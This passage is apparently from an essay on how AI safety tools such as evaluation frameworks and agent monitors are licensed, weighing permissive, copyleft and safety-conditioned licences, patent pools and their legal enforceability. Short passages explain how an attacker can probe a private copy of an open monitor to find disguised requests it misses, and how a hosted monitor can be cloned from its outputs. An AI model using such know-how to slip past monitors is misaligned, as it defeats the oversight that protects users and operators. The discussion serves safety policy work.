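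A permissive licence makes it easier to change stewards, because the new maintainers already have permission to use every past contribution. If a steward stops maintaining a tool, users can carry on from the last public version, whereas a closed tool may disappear with its owner.

They would still need money. In autumn 2025, Arcadia expected £53,000 from AISI for three months of work on Inspect Evals. The extra $50,000 from donors was meant to bring its budget to £90,000, enough for the equivalent of about three full-time staff. At that rate, the library would cost about £360,000 a year, which is small compared with the budgets of the organisations that use it.

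### Volvo's seat belt and Tesla's patents

Advocates of giving safety technology away often cite two car makers. In the popular story, Volvo invented the modern seat belt, gave up the patent at the expense of its sales, and saved a million lives.

Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, patented a three-point seat belt in 1955. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin later designed a better version, with a low anchor beside the hip, that people could fasten with one hand. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and received a US patent in 1962. It kept the patent but, by its own account, let other manufacturers use the design for free. It is unclear how much royalty income Volvo gave up or whether it lost any sales.

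Making the design free didn't by itself get people to wear seat belts. US regulators required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but in 1984 only about 14% of Americans wore a belt. That year New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear one. Other states followed, and use rose above 80% in the mid-2000s. In a 2015 study for the US road safety agency, Charles Kahane estimated that seat belts of all kinds had saved about 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Volvo's estimate of a million is for the whole world. Neither estimate shows how many of those people would have died if Volvo had charged a modest royalty.

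Volvo's decision probably made regulation easier, because governments could require shoulder belts without forcing every car maker to pay one competitor. Similarly, it could be easier to require companies to monitor their AI agents if a good open monitor already existed.

Tesla's record supports unconditional release even less. In a June 2014 blog post, Elon Musk promised that Tesla wouldn't sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". Tesla kept the patents, although people often describe this as giving them away, and its formal pledge defines good faith strictly. A company loses its protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, enforces a patent against anyone else's electric vehicle technology, challenges a Tesla patent or sells imitations of Tesla's products. These conditions are much broader than the patent clause in Apache 2.0.

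The pledge had little visible effect on other car makers. No large manufacturer adopted Tesla's charging connector over the next eight years. Tesla published the connector's specifications in November 2022, and Ford and General Motors agreed to adopt it in 2023, in deals that also gave their customers access to Tesla's chargers. The chargers were probably worth more to the two companies than the patents. Toyota's 2015 offer, which advocates say followed Tesla's example, covered hydrogen fuel cells, and the part for vehicles lasted only until the end of 2020.

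Both companies gave up the right to sue over an invention, but their competitors still had to build the product. Someone who downloads Inspect gets the working tool, so its adoption is better evidence about open software than either precedent.

### Permissive or copyleft

A company can take a permissively licensed monitor, improve it and keep the improvements secret. Copyleft is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how the company uses its new version.

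| What the company does with its improved monitor | MIT or Apache 2.0 | GPL | AGPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it privately on its own systems | May keep the code secret | May keep the code secret | May generally keep the code secret |
| Gives copies to customers | May keep the code secret | Must give those customers the code | Must give those customers the code |
| Lets customers use it over the internet | May keep the code secret | May keep the code secret | Must offer those customers the code |

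The first row matters most for AI laboratories, because they run many safety tools only on their own models and their staff's coding agents. A laboratory could double the accuracy of a copyleft monitor without ever having to share the change.

Copyleft licenses can still deter a laboratory from using a tool. Google's public rules for its engineers ban AGPL code because the company worries that it might have to release its own code if the two were mixed. A safety team there would struggle to use an AGPL monitor even for work that would never trigger the sharing requirement. The Mozilla Public License is a compromise that requires anyone who distributes the software to share changes to the original files but lets them keep separate files closed, even in the same product.

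Companies also have a reason to share improvements when no licence requires it. Inspect changes often, and a team with private changes to the code may have to check or repair them after every update. If Inspect's maintainers accept the changes, the maintainers take over much of that work. Apollo planned to contribute improvements to the way Inspect handles settings and catches programming errors. These would help most users, and Apollo would lose no competitive advantage by sharing them.

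A company that sells monitors would be reluctant to share a better way of catching dangerous actions. Copyleft is most useful here because it would require the company to share the method with its customers, who could then pass it on. A permissive licence therefore seems better for a testing framework that laboratories mostly use in private, though the choice is closer for a monitor that competitors might resell.

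### Tools that can also do harm

The main objection to unconditional release is that some safety tools also help people build more capable AI or find weaknesses in existing systems. For example, a difficult programming test with automatic marking can show whether a model has become dangerous. A permissive licence also lets developers use the test for training, by having a model attempt it thousands of times and rewarding the successful attempts.

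An open monitor also gives attackers something to practise on. Suppose it misses 1% of the ways to disguise a harmful request. Someone with a private copy can try 500 disguises and expect about five to work, and nobody else will see the 495 or so that fail. If the monitor ran only as a hosted service, the operator could notice the failed attempts and close the account. A company can make a practised attack less reliable by adding private rules, but it can't assume the attack will fail.

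Supporters of open release reply that a developer doesn't have to publish everything at once. Osprey's code is public, but each platform can keep its own rules private. A developer can publish a testing framework and hold back the most sensitive questions. AISI describes its engineering playbook as a release of "parts of" its research software.

A developer can also release a tool in stages, starting with a small group of testers and fixing the problems they find before giving more people access. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published four versions between February and November, from smallest to largest, while looking for misuse. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before the last release.

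Withholding code may offer less protection as AI improves. In October 2026, UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, such as a published paper. If agents can do this, a developer who publishes the paper but restricts the code only delays others from getting the tool.

The objection is strongest when the developer can't undo a release. Nobody can recall copies of Inspect Evals either, but its tests will gradually stop working if nobody maintains them. A downloaded model, by contrast, can keep working for years without updates, and its new owner can retrain it. In another study that month, UK AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might defeat it. A collection of working attacks is also hard to take back, although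 it becomes less dangerous as developers fix the weaknesses the attacks exploit.

François says that some of the most urgently needed child safety tools are still not openly available. An open detector of abuse images would help small platforms that can't afford a commercial one, but offenders could use it to find out which images it misses. A free hosted service would avoid giving offenders a copy, but its operator would have to decide who can use it.

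## The case for licences conditioned on safety practice

A permissive licence gives a tool to careful and careless developers on equal terms. A safety-conditioned licence also offers the tool free of charge, but only to developers that follow stated practices, such as testing their models. This gives a company that wants the tool a reason to follow those practices even if it cares little about safety.

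People who favour permissive licences worry that conditions drive users away, but supporters of conditions care more about how they change the users who stay. A monitoring tool catches some of a company's accidents, and a licence condition might also get the company to test its models, report what goes wrong and let auditors in. If it does, the tool could do more good than it would under a permissive licence, even with fewer users.

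Some supporters also see licences as a way to act before governments do. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, wrote its own licences partly because it thought AI laws might take years to come into force.

### Forbidding bad uses and requiring good practice

An honest company can comply with a ban on using a model for fraud without spending money or changing how it works. If a licence requires outside testers to attack the model before release, every company has to pay for them, but the tests may reveal problems that nobody intended.

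If a licence only forbids certain uses, the owner of the technology has to discover violations, and may never do so because fraudsters hide what they do. A licence that requires good practice can instead make users prove that they comply, for example by showing an audit certificate, though most of the burden falls on honest users. Nearly all existing licences with ethical conditions only forbid uses.

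The best-known licences that restrict use are the OpenRAIL licences, the free and open branch of the Responsible AI Licenses. Anyone may use, adapt, share or sell the licensed model if they follow a list of restrictions. The Conversation's *AI* lists examples such as bans on breaking the law, impersonating people without their consent and discriminating against them. Developers can add bans that suit their own technology, and anyone who adapts the model must pass on at least the same restrictions. A company can comply with all of these restrictions without doing any safety testing.

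OpenRAIL licences spread widely. When Llama 2 was Meta's current model, The Conversation counted more than 35,000 models under them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with more than 81,000 under permissive licences. Some of those 35,000 models probably carried the restrictions only because their developers had adapted an earlier model that already had them. For example, Freedom of Development Project included a list of prohibited uses in its *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* so that people could apply this variant to models derived from Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence has such a list. The project warns that the list stops the variant from being a free software licence and recommends it only for those models.

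AI2 went further with its ImpACT licences. *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, by Dumas, Nam and colleagues, describes them as covering any model or dataset. Lawyers, ethicists and scientists rate the risk of a release as low, medium or high. They consider how likely it is to contribute to harms such as discrimination, leaks of private information and cyberattacks, and how bad those harms would be. A higher rating brings tighter controls.

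Besides forbidding certain uses, the ImpACT licences require developers to publish a Derivative Impact Report before releasing a new model or dataset derived from AI2's. The report covers the intended uses, funding, energy consumption and sources of data. To encourage frank reports, the licences protect developers from some liability for what they disclose in good faith. AI2 may also name on its website anyone who breaks the use restrictions. Dumas and colleagues expected enforcement to come mostly from community pressure, with lawsuits as a supplement.

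A duty to report is a safety practice, though a modest one, because the developer must disclose where its data came from but doesn't have to test the model or fix anything.

AI2 had planned to use the ImpACT licences for its OLMo language models, but it released the first of them under Apache 2.0 in February 2024. That April it also moved Dolma, the dataset used to train OLMo, from an ImpACT licence to an ordinary open-data licence. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is also under Apache 2.0. AI2 came closer than any other institute to requiring good practice in a public licence, but it now uses standard terms for its main models.

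Nvidia has also chosen permissive terms. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, and announced that Nvidia would use it for future releases in several of its open model families (Linux Foundation, 2026).

### A GPL for safety

*A Viral License for AI Safety*, a post by Vendrov and Kozak on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the fullest proposal for requiring good practice. They observe that AI researchers constantly build on each other's code and models. The GPL relies on this kind of reuse to spread free software, because its sharing terms carry over to any program that people distribute with GPL code in it. Vendrov and Kozak wondered whether a licence could spread safety practices in the same way, so that the first AGI would come from developers who had promised to follow them.

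They suggested several possible clauses. One would require an outside audit, and another a fixed list of practices, including red-teaming and training the model to withstand attacks. A third would make a developer show its model to an independent safety researcher before releasing it, or give the community a week's warning and a detailed description, without the code or weights. More ambitious ideas included requiring developers to share very large profits with the rest of the world, or to stop competing with a safer developer that was close to building AGI and help it instead.

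One reader objected that large companies mostly avoid GPL software and write their own versions. Google has more data and engineers than almost anyone, so it could easily do the same with safety-licensed code. Vendrov answered that the GPL threatens a company's ability to keep its software private, whereas most of the proposed clauses would add only a small overhead. Another reader noted that a company could keep all its profits under a safety licence. The first reader largely conceded.

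I think the objection still holds despite the concession, because even a company that doesn't feel threatened would build its own version if that were cheaper than complying.

Another reader doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to say whether the company was complying. "Uphold user agency", one of the principles on the menu, would be too vague. "Get an audit every year" might be clear enough if the licence also specified who could do the audit and what they had to check.

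### Patent pledges that depend on conduct

Patent owners can make similar offers by promising not to sue people who meet a condition. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to patents* (2025) to use its patents only defensively, but the promise doesn't protect anyone who makes or helps with a legal claim against the company, or who engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception protects only OpenAI and its customers, although it sounds like a safety condition. A developer that released a dangerous model could remain covered by the pledge as long as the victims used other products, while a competitor that won over OpenAI's customers might arguably lose coverage. The patent law scholar Dennis Crouch criticised the pledge in October 2024, noting that OpenAI had defined neither "defensively" nor "harm". He also found that it covered only a handful of issued patents, so there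 was little to gain by qualifying. He contrasted the pledge with IBM's irrevocable promise in 2005 not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software.

Companies were much more generous in the Open COVID Pledge of 2020, which invited them to license their patents and copyrights free of charge for fighting the pandemic. More than 30 organisations joined, most of them between March and June. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Uber offered every patent they owned. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, offered only some of its US patents, and limited the offer to US persons and to the period before June 2021.

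The standard licence limited what people could use an invention for but didn't regulate how carefully they worked. Someone who used a patented sensor in a badly made ventilator was within its terms. The pledge is still a useful precedent for sharing, because it shows that large companies will sometimes share whole portfolios for a public purpose. But they did so in an emergency, and for a purpose mostly outside their normal business.

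### The patent commons of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL. Each member gives all the others a free licence to any of its patents that they would otherwise infringe by making or using AI foundation models and the software that supports them. Members pay $25,000 a year, with possible discounts for young companies. SAIL had 11 members by late November, according to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026). CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) points out that members share only patents, so they don't have to hand over code.

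The licence covers a lot of safety technology, including software designed mainly for model testing, model monitoring, safety mechanisms, capability controls or oversight.

SAIL doesn't appear to require any safety practice in return, so a member that released a model without testing it would keep its licence. Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*, an analysis by lawyers, lists the only grounds on which a company can lose its membership or have its licence suspended: a change of control, withdrawal, unpaid fees, breach of certain warranties and "defensive suspension". Companies normally use warranties to confirm facts such as their authority to sign, so a safety duty there would be surprising. Defensive suspension applies to a member that sues another over the shared technology, attacks another's patents, or helps an outsider do either. It also applies to a member on a US government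 restricted list if keeping the licence would break export law.

SAIL may make it harder for its members to impose safety conditions later. A member can't take back the licences it has given, even by leaving, and anyone who buys its patents has to honour them. If Anthropic patents a better way to monitor agents, and the method falls within SAIL's field, Meta and Microsoft can use it without an audit. Anthropic could still set conditions for companies outside SAIL, which in April included OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI.

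SAIL's members could in theory add a safety condition, but a member that votes against an amendment can keep the rights it has received under the old terms. The most safety-minded members also may not have much to bargain with. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, reported estimates that IBM held about 60% of the patents that would qualify and Microsoft about 32%, while Anthropic held 0.3%.

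SAIL's most useful feature for anyone designing a safety-conditioned commons is that each new member makes the offer more valuable. When Canon joined, the number of patent families (groups of related patents) that members owned rose from 33,000 to more than 62,000, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*. Most of these probably have little to do with foundation models, since only about 4% of IBM's portfolio and 3% of Microsoft's would qualify. But a company may find it hard to ignore conditions set by fifty patent owners, even if it could ignore those set by one.

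### A worked example

Suppose a nonprofit has built a tool called Tally, which checks that the model a company runs for its customers is the one it tested. A hospital that pays for an AI service can't easily tell whether the supplier has switched to a cheaper, untested version. With Tally, the supplier can prove that it hasn't, and hospitals and banks will pay more for that proof.

The nonprofit first decides what to license. It owns the copyright in the code, a patent on the checking method and the name "Tally", which suppliers want to show their customers. The name matters because a competitor can write its own program but can't call it Tally.

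Next, the nonprofit decides who has to meet the condition. A doctoral student shouldn't need an audit to study the code, so it applies the condition only to companies that train a "covered model", which it defines as one that cost more than £10 million to train. Everyone else can use Tally freely, which may also help with the US tax rule on nondiscriminatory access. The condition has to cover any use of Tally on the company's models, as well as use by its staff, or the company could pay a small contractor to run Tally for it.

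An annex lists the required practices:

1. Before releasing a covered model, the company tests by a published method whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to avoid human control.
2. A named executive signs a record of the results and the reasons for releasing the model.
3. The company monitors every AI agent that can run commands on its systems, and keeps the logs for a year.
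4. The company reports serious accidents to the nonprofit within 14 days.

These duties apply to all the company's covered models, including those on which it never runs Tally. Otherwise the company could follow the rules for the model it sells to hospitals and neglect the rest. Complying with the wider duty costs more, so fewer companies will accept it.

The annex doesn't require a model to pass the tests. A company could find a danger, record a weak justification and release the model anyway. The nonprofit could forbid this, but it would then be deciding which models companies may release, and few developers would give a small charity that power in exchange for one tool.

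Independent assessors check whether each company follows the practices. If companies chose and paid their own assessors, a strict one might lose its clients. The companies therefore pay into a common fund, and the nonprofit assigns the assessors and pays them from it. The nonprofit could take its criteria from a standards body. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced one candidate, the Appia Foundation, which is to produce testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for auditing AI systems. Vendrov and Kozak suggested a committee of respected experts, perhaps with an automated benchmark so that the committee need not judge every case. A benchmark would be cheap, but developers could train their models to pass it.

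Certificates also simplify any later dispute, because a court can easily check whether a company had a valid certificate on a given date but would struggle to decide whether the company had been careful enough. The court might still decline to enforce the condition.

The core of the licence might read:

> Anyone may use, copy and change Tally for free, with one exception. A company that trains a covered model may use Tally on that model, or pay someone else to do so, only while the company holds a current safety certificate. An approved assessor will give a one-year certificate to any company that follows every practice in the annex for all its covered models. If a company breaks this rule, we will explain how in writing, and the company will then have 60 days to fix the breach. If it does not, its permission ends, but it may keep running Tally for six more months on models that customers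 already use. It can regain permission as soon as it earns a new certificate. Anyone who gives someone a copy of Tally, changed or not, must include these terms, and the recipient then has permission directly from us on the same terms.

The last paragraph is the flow-down clause. Because each user gets permission directly from the nonprofit, a break in the chain doesn't affect the people further along. But the clause makes Tally hard to combine with other software. The GPL forbids anyone who distributes GPL code from adding restrictions, so a developer couldn't distribute a program that combined Tally with GPL code. If a dozen safety tools each had their own annex, a company that used them all would have to comply with every annex.

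The 60-day period gives an honest company time to correct a mistake. SAIL allows 30 days to drop a lawsuit before a suspension takes effect, and version 3 of the GPL restores the rights of a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of being notified. A new round of safety tests could take longer than 30 days.

Ending the licence takes a safety tool away from a company that has just proved careless. The six-month extension is meant to protect hospitals that already rely on Tally, but it also softens the penalty. The nonprofit could add pressure without making anyone less safe by immediately withdrawing the company's right to advertise with the Tally name.

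### When the standards change

The annex will go out of date as researchers invent better tests and models develop new dangers. Vendrov and Kozak considered requiring every user to always follow the latest version of the licence. A company that had built its business on Tally would then have to accept any new terms the nonprofit set. They saw that this could put companies off, and Vendrov later singled it out as the one clause that might frighten a company as much as the GPL does.

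Many public licences make later versions optional. For example, one plain-English licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lets users follow any later version. This is too weak for a safety licence, because a company would stay with the version that is easiest to comply with.

The Open Invention Network (2026), a patent commons for open-source software and the model for SAIL, has more than 4,000 members who agree not to use their patents against Linux and related software. In January it introduced a new agreement with annual fees for larger companies. Existing members kept their old protection free of charge, but had to sign the new agreement to get protection for more than 650 additional software packages.

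Tally's nonprofit could do the same with its updates. A company that joined under the 2026 annex could keep using the 2026 version of Tally under those rules, but it would have to accept the 2027 annex to get the 2027 version. This works only if the updates are worth having, and Tally would need frequent ones because people will keep finding ways to fool it. The nonprofit should also publish each new annex a year in advance and let the licensed companies comment on it. Without a limit like this, it could attract companies with easy rules and tighten them once leaving had become expensive.

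### When the offer is worth taking

A company will accept the condition only if Tally is worth more to it than the cost of compliance plus whatever it could gain from the best substitute. Let *V* be the yearly value of the tool to the company, *C* the extra yearly cost of the required practices, and *S* the yearly value of the substitute after paying for it. The company accepts if

*V* − *C* > *S*.

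Suppose Tally is worth £5 million a year to a company and complying with the licence costs £2 million, leaving the company £3 million better off. It will refuse the licence if the best substitute would leave it £4 million better off, but accept if the substitute would leave it only £1 million better off.

Only the extra cost of complying counts, so a company that already follows the practices will readily accept the licence and change little. The three companies in the table each value Tally at £5 million and the substitute at £1 million, so each would pay up to £4 million to comply.

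| Company | Extra cost of compliance | Does it accept? | Change in its safety practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | £0.1 million | Yes | Almost none |
| Middling | £2 million | Yes | Adopts all of them |
| Careless | £6 million | No | None, and it goes without Tally |

The licence mainly changes the behaviour of the middling company. It may also keep the careful company from dropping its safety practices, since it would then lose the tool. With the £4 million substitute, the limit falls to £1 million, and only the careful company accepts. The condition would then deprive the middling company of a good tool and achieve nothing in return.

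The value of a substitute can change quickly. Suppose a copy as good as Tally would cost £4 million a year to write and maintain. A company that did this alone would make a net gain of £1 million, so it would do better to accept the licence. But if four companies shared the work, each would pay £1 million and make a net gain of £4 million, and all four would refuse. Coding agents could have the same effect by cutting the cost of the copy by three-quarters. Companies that accept the licence when the tool is new may therefore refuse it two years later.

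Tool owners can give companies a stronger incentive to comply by accepting the same safety certificate. Suppose three tools are each worth £1 million a year more to a company than their substitutes. The company wouldn't spend £2 million a year on compliance to get just one of them, but all three together are worth £3 million more, and it has to comply only once. This is the best argument for a safety-conditioned version of SAIL, and for a single shared annex instead of many competing ones.

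A deeper difficulty is choosing what to offer. An alarm that protects strangers could be worth a great deal to the public but very little to the developer, so it would give the developer little reason to accept the licence's conditions. Tally gives developers a stronger reason because customers pay for the proof it provides.

Developers would accept much stricter conditions in exchange for something that made their models cheaper to train or more capable. But sharing it would speed up the development of the systems the conditions are supposed to make safer. The owner would have to judge whether the extra care was worth the extra speed, and that judgement would be hard to check.

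### Choosing a lever

The calculation assumes that a company can't take the tool and ignore the condition. How easily it could do so depends on the kind of right the owner uses.

| Lever | What gives the owner its power | Whom it binds | How a developer might avoid the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public licence | Copyright in the code | Anyone who copies or adapts the code | Write a new program that does the same job |
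| Signed contract | The developer's own promise | Only the developer that signed | Refuse to sign, or get the tool from somebody else |
| Patent licence | A patent on the method | Anyone who uses the method where the patent applies | Find a different method, or work in another country |
| Hosted access | Control of the servers | Anyone with an account | Build a substitute |

A public licence takes the least work to offer, because thousands of people can accept it without contacting the owner. The owner may never learn who they are and can't ask unknown users for proof of a certificate, so a public licence is better suited to banning harmful uses than to requiring certification.

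With a signed contract, the owner knows who has promised what and can ask for terms that would be unusual in a public licence, such as the right to inspect records or an agreed payment for each breach. Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, licenses predictive models of cells in roughly this way. The agreement names the licensee and takes effect only when Arc confirms it by email. But each agreement takes staff time, and an engineer who wants to try a tool right away may not wait for the reply.

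A patent is the best way to deal with companies that would rather write their own version. In the earlier example, four companies shared the cost of a copy and each gained £4 million. If the copy used Tally's patented method, they would need the nonprofit's permission to use the copy too. But the nonprofit would have to publish the method, pay for a patent in each country that mattered, and then detect when somebody used the method. Detection would be hard if a laboratory ran a copied monitor only on its own computers, because outsiders would see little of it.

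Hosted access gives the owner the quickest remedy, because the owner can close an account in minutes without going to court. The owner can also see how customers use the tool, but developers have to trust the owner with their data. A laboratory might let an outside service query its model but would be far more reluctant to upload the weights for an interpretability tool to examine. Hosting also costs money every month, and if the owner's servers failed, every customer would lose the tool at once.

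The nonprofit behind Tally could combine these options by publishing the code under the licence above, signing a contract with each company that applies for a certificate, and keeping the patent for use against copies. It could also host a public register of the models that Tally has checked. Hospitals would soon learn to look for their supplier there, and a supplier that had written its own version of Tally would still not be listed.

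## Whether a safety condition can be enforced

Suppose an AI developer called Norcross downloads Tally, the imaginary checking tool from the worked licence, and runs it on a model it sells to hospitals. In this simpler version of the licence, developers may use Tally only if they get an outside audit before deployment. Norcross is behind schedule, so it skips the audit and releases the model.

The nonprofit that owns Tally wants to enforce the audit term against Norcross. To do so, it must own something that Norcross couldn't use without permission, and the term must have bound Norcross. The nonprofit must also find out about the breach, be entitled to sue, and win a remedy that justifies the expense. Most of the law discussed here is American because the leading cases are.

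### Conditions and promises

The terms of a licence can be conditions or promises. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. A promise, or covenant, is something the user agrees to do in return for permission. A user who breaks a promise still has permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract, which usually brings much weaker remedies.

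In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away model railway software under an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court saw this as a contract dispute at most. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user did these things, and the court read those words as setting conditions. It also accepted that authors who charge nothing can still have an economic interest in being credited.

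In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court for the western states, including California, held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach is connected to one of the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to copy, alter or distribute the work. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game World of Warcraft while the player was away. Blizzard, which makes the game, banned such programs in its terms. Running the game copies it into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that a player who used Glider had lost permission to make that copy and was infringing copyright. The court rejected this argument because cheating at a game isn't connected to any of those rights. If Blizzard were right, the court reasoned, a software owner could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by writing a condition against it.

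Jacobsen's terms would pass this test because they governed how people copied and distributed his files. The audit term probably wouldn't. Its "only if" wording is the language of a condition, which satisfies *Jacobsen*, but Norcross copied Tally as the licence allowed. Norcross failed to hire someone to examine a different piece of software, and copyright in Tally doesn't give the nonprofit control over that. A court that followed *MDY* would probably treat requirements to audit software, monitor agents or report accidents as promises. The flow-down clause is more likely to pass the test than the safety practices it is supposed to spread, because it governs what people must do when they distribute copies.

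The nonprofit could try to avoid this problem by offering the licence only to developers that have already had an audit. Norcross would then never have had permission, like a business using software licensed only to students. A court might accept this or treat it as the same term in different words. Courts outside the western states also don't have to follow *MDY*.

A safer route is to end the licence. Tally's licence ends if a company doesn't fix a breach within 60 days. If Norcross keeps copying Tally after that, it commits ordinary copyright infringement, and the reason it lost permission matters much less. But the copyright claim covers only what Norcross does with Tally after the licence ends, and Norcross can avoid it by deleting Tally. The unaudited release remains a contract matter.

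### When the tool is a trained model

All of this assumes that the nonprofit owns a copyright, which it almost certainly does for code that people have written. But some safety tools are trained models, which users download mostly as a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably doesn't protect weights at all.

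Their first reason is that US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which doesn't make someone the author of the result. Developers choose the data and training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The second reason is that copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for calculating outputs.

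Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though they are also long strings of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights don't translate any human-written text. Henderson and Lemley also consider whether weights could be protected as a compilation of the training data, but developers generally don't own that data, and scraping everything available takes little creativity. A developer could train a model to memorise text the developer owns, then claim the weights as a copy of that text. But authors are suing AI companies on much the same theory, so the companies would hardly want to support it.

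The argument is persuasive, but courts had not tested it when the paper was written. If it is right, a copyright condition on a monitor's weights fails regardless of *MDY*, because Norcross never needed permission to copy them. Copyright may well protect the software that runs the weights, but users can usually switch to another program.

The same requirement for a human author could weaken copyright in ordinary code as coding agents write more of it. A nonprofit that wants to rely on copyright should therefore keep a record of what its staff wrote, selected and rearranged.

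### Patents and home-made copies

If the nonprofit licenses its patent on Tally's checking method only to audited developers, an unaudited developer that runs the method is doing what the patent lets the nonprofit forbid. The license condition is therefore tied much more closely to the owner's exclusive right than it was in *MDY*.

Software patents are also hard to get and even harder to enforce, according to the law firm MBHB in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024). It adds that litigation is so expensive that companies usually sue only when an infringer has hurt their finances or reputation. A charity that gives its tool away would seldom lose money to an infringer, and it would have less to spend on lawyers than a company.

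Norcross could avoid the audit by having coding agents write a cheap substitute for Tally. Without a patent, the nonprofit can't stop this, though a rewrite that closely follows Tally's code can still infringe copyright.

A trained model can also be copied through its outputs. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made a small model called Alpaca by collecting replies from an OpenAI model and training one of Meta's models on them. Someone with access to a hosted monitor could send it thousands of agent transcripts, record which ones it flagged, and train a replacement on the results. The owner could forbid this in its terms, but Henderson and Lemley think bans on training competing models are the least likely of all AI terms to survive in court, because they restrict competition and the copying of material that copyright doesn't protect.

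### Suing for breach of contract

For a contract claim, the nonprofit first has to show that Norcross agreed to the audit. In US courts, clicking "accept" is normally enough, and using a website with a conspicuous link to its terms is often enough too. But if Norcross got a monitor's weights from somebody who had re-uploaded them without the licence, it may never have agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. A contract binds only those who made it, so the nonprofit might have a claim against the person who removed the licence but none against Norcross.

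Federal copyright law can also override a contract that tries to create something like a private copyright, and courts disagree about when. In 1996 one appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties generally survives, since it binds only them. In 2022 another rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court thought it was trying to control copying by contract. In 2024 a California judge used a broader version of this reasoning against X, the social network, which had sued a company for collecting public posts.

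An audit term should do better than Genius's terms did. Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms have the best chance when they are specific and have little to do with copying. Auditing Norcross's model has nothing to do with copying Tally, which helps the nonprofit here even though it ruins its copyright claim. A signed agreement would be safer still, because the judge in X's case distinguished terms imposed on the whole world from a deal negotiated by two sophisticated parties.

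### Finding out, and deciding to sue

The nonprofit may never learn that Norcross skipped the audit. It can see that a model is on sale, but it can't tell whether Norcross ran Tally on it unless Norcross advertises that or appears on the public register. Without a signed contract that lets it inspect Norcross's records, the nonprofit would probably depend on an employee speaking up.

Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), a set of seminar slides, recommends first writing to the user, then asking the hosting platform to remove the material, and going to court last. Asking the platform helps when somebody has posted a copy publicly. When people began sharing Meta's Llama model without authorisation in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted it. It gave up after the model had spread and some recipients had contested the requests. A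 platform can't do much about Norcross, because Norcross hasn't posted anything.

Only a copyright's owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. If outside contributors to Tally haven't transferred their rights, the nonprofit may be able to sue only over the parts its own staff wrote. Patients harmed by Norcross's model might have claims under negligence or product liability law, but they normally couldn't enforce a licence they weren't party to.

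The nonprofit might also prefer not to sue, because Norcross, or a company like it, could be a donor or pay into the fund for assessors. Large AI companies have a different reason for caution. Henderson and Lemley point out that these companies collect data from websites whose terms forbid it, so a ruling that made such terms easier to enforce could hurt them more than it helped. A small safety nonprofit doesn't have that conflict and would make a more sympathetic plaintiff, but it might have to find a lawyer willing to work for free.

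### What a court could order

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the owner in the position it would have been in if the user had kept its promise. The nonprofit charges nothing for Tally, so Norcross's breach hasn't cost it a fee, and the harm falls on patients and the public. The nonprofit might therefore win only a token sum. A signed contract could set a payment in advance, but US courts won't enforce an amount that looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

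A court can sometimes order a party to do what it promised if money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, a condition this case fits quite well. Judges dislike supervising long-running work, though, so the nonprofit would be more likely to get an order for one audit than an order to monitor agents properly for a year.

If Norcross goes on using Tally after losing permission, copyright offers more. The court could order it to stop and award the owner the profits from the infringement, which might be large if hospitals had paid extra for Tally's proof. Instead of those profits, an owner that registered its copyright in time can choose a sum set by statute, normally $750 to $30,000 for each work and at most $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. Tally is one work, so if an audit cost $200,000, even the maximum would be less than Norcross had saved by skipping it, though the court could add legal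 fees.

| Claim against Norcross | Main difficulty | What a court might order |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, for skipping the audit | The audit has no connection with copying Tally | Probably nothing |
| Copyright, for using Tally after permission ended | Norcross can simply stop using it | Stop using Tally, and pay damages or profits |
| Contract, for skipping the audit | Showing agreement and a loss | Pay a small sum, or possibly run the audit |
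| Patent, for using the method without permission | Getting a valid patent and detecting the use | Pay a royalty, and perhaps stop |

Only the contract claim could lead directly to an audit. The nonprofit could still use a copyright claim as a threat and offer to drop it if Norcross paid for an audit.

Enforcing a safety condition in court could take years. Jacobsen sued in 2006 and didn't settle until 2010, two years after he won on appeal. An AI developer could replace its model several times in four years.

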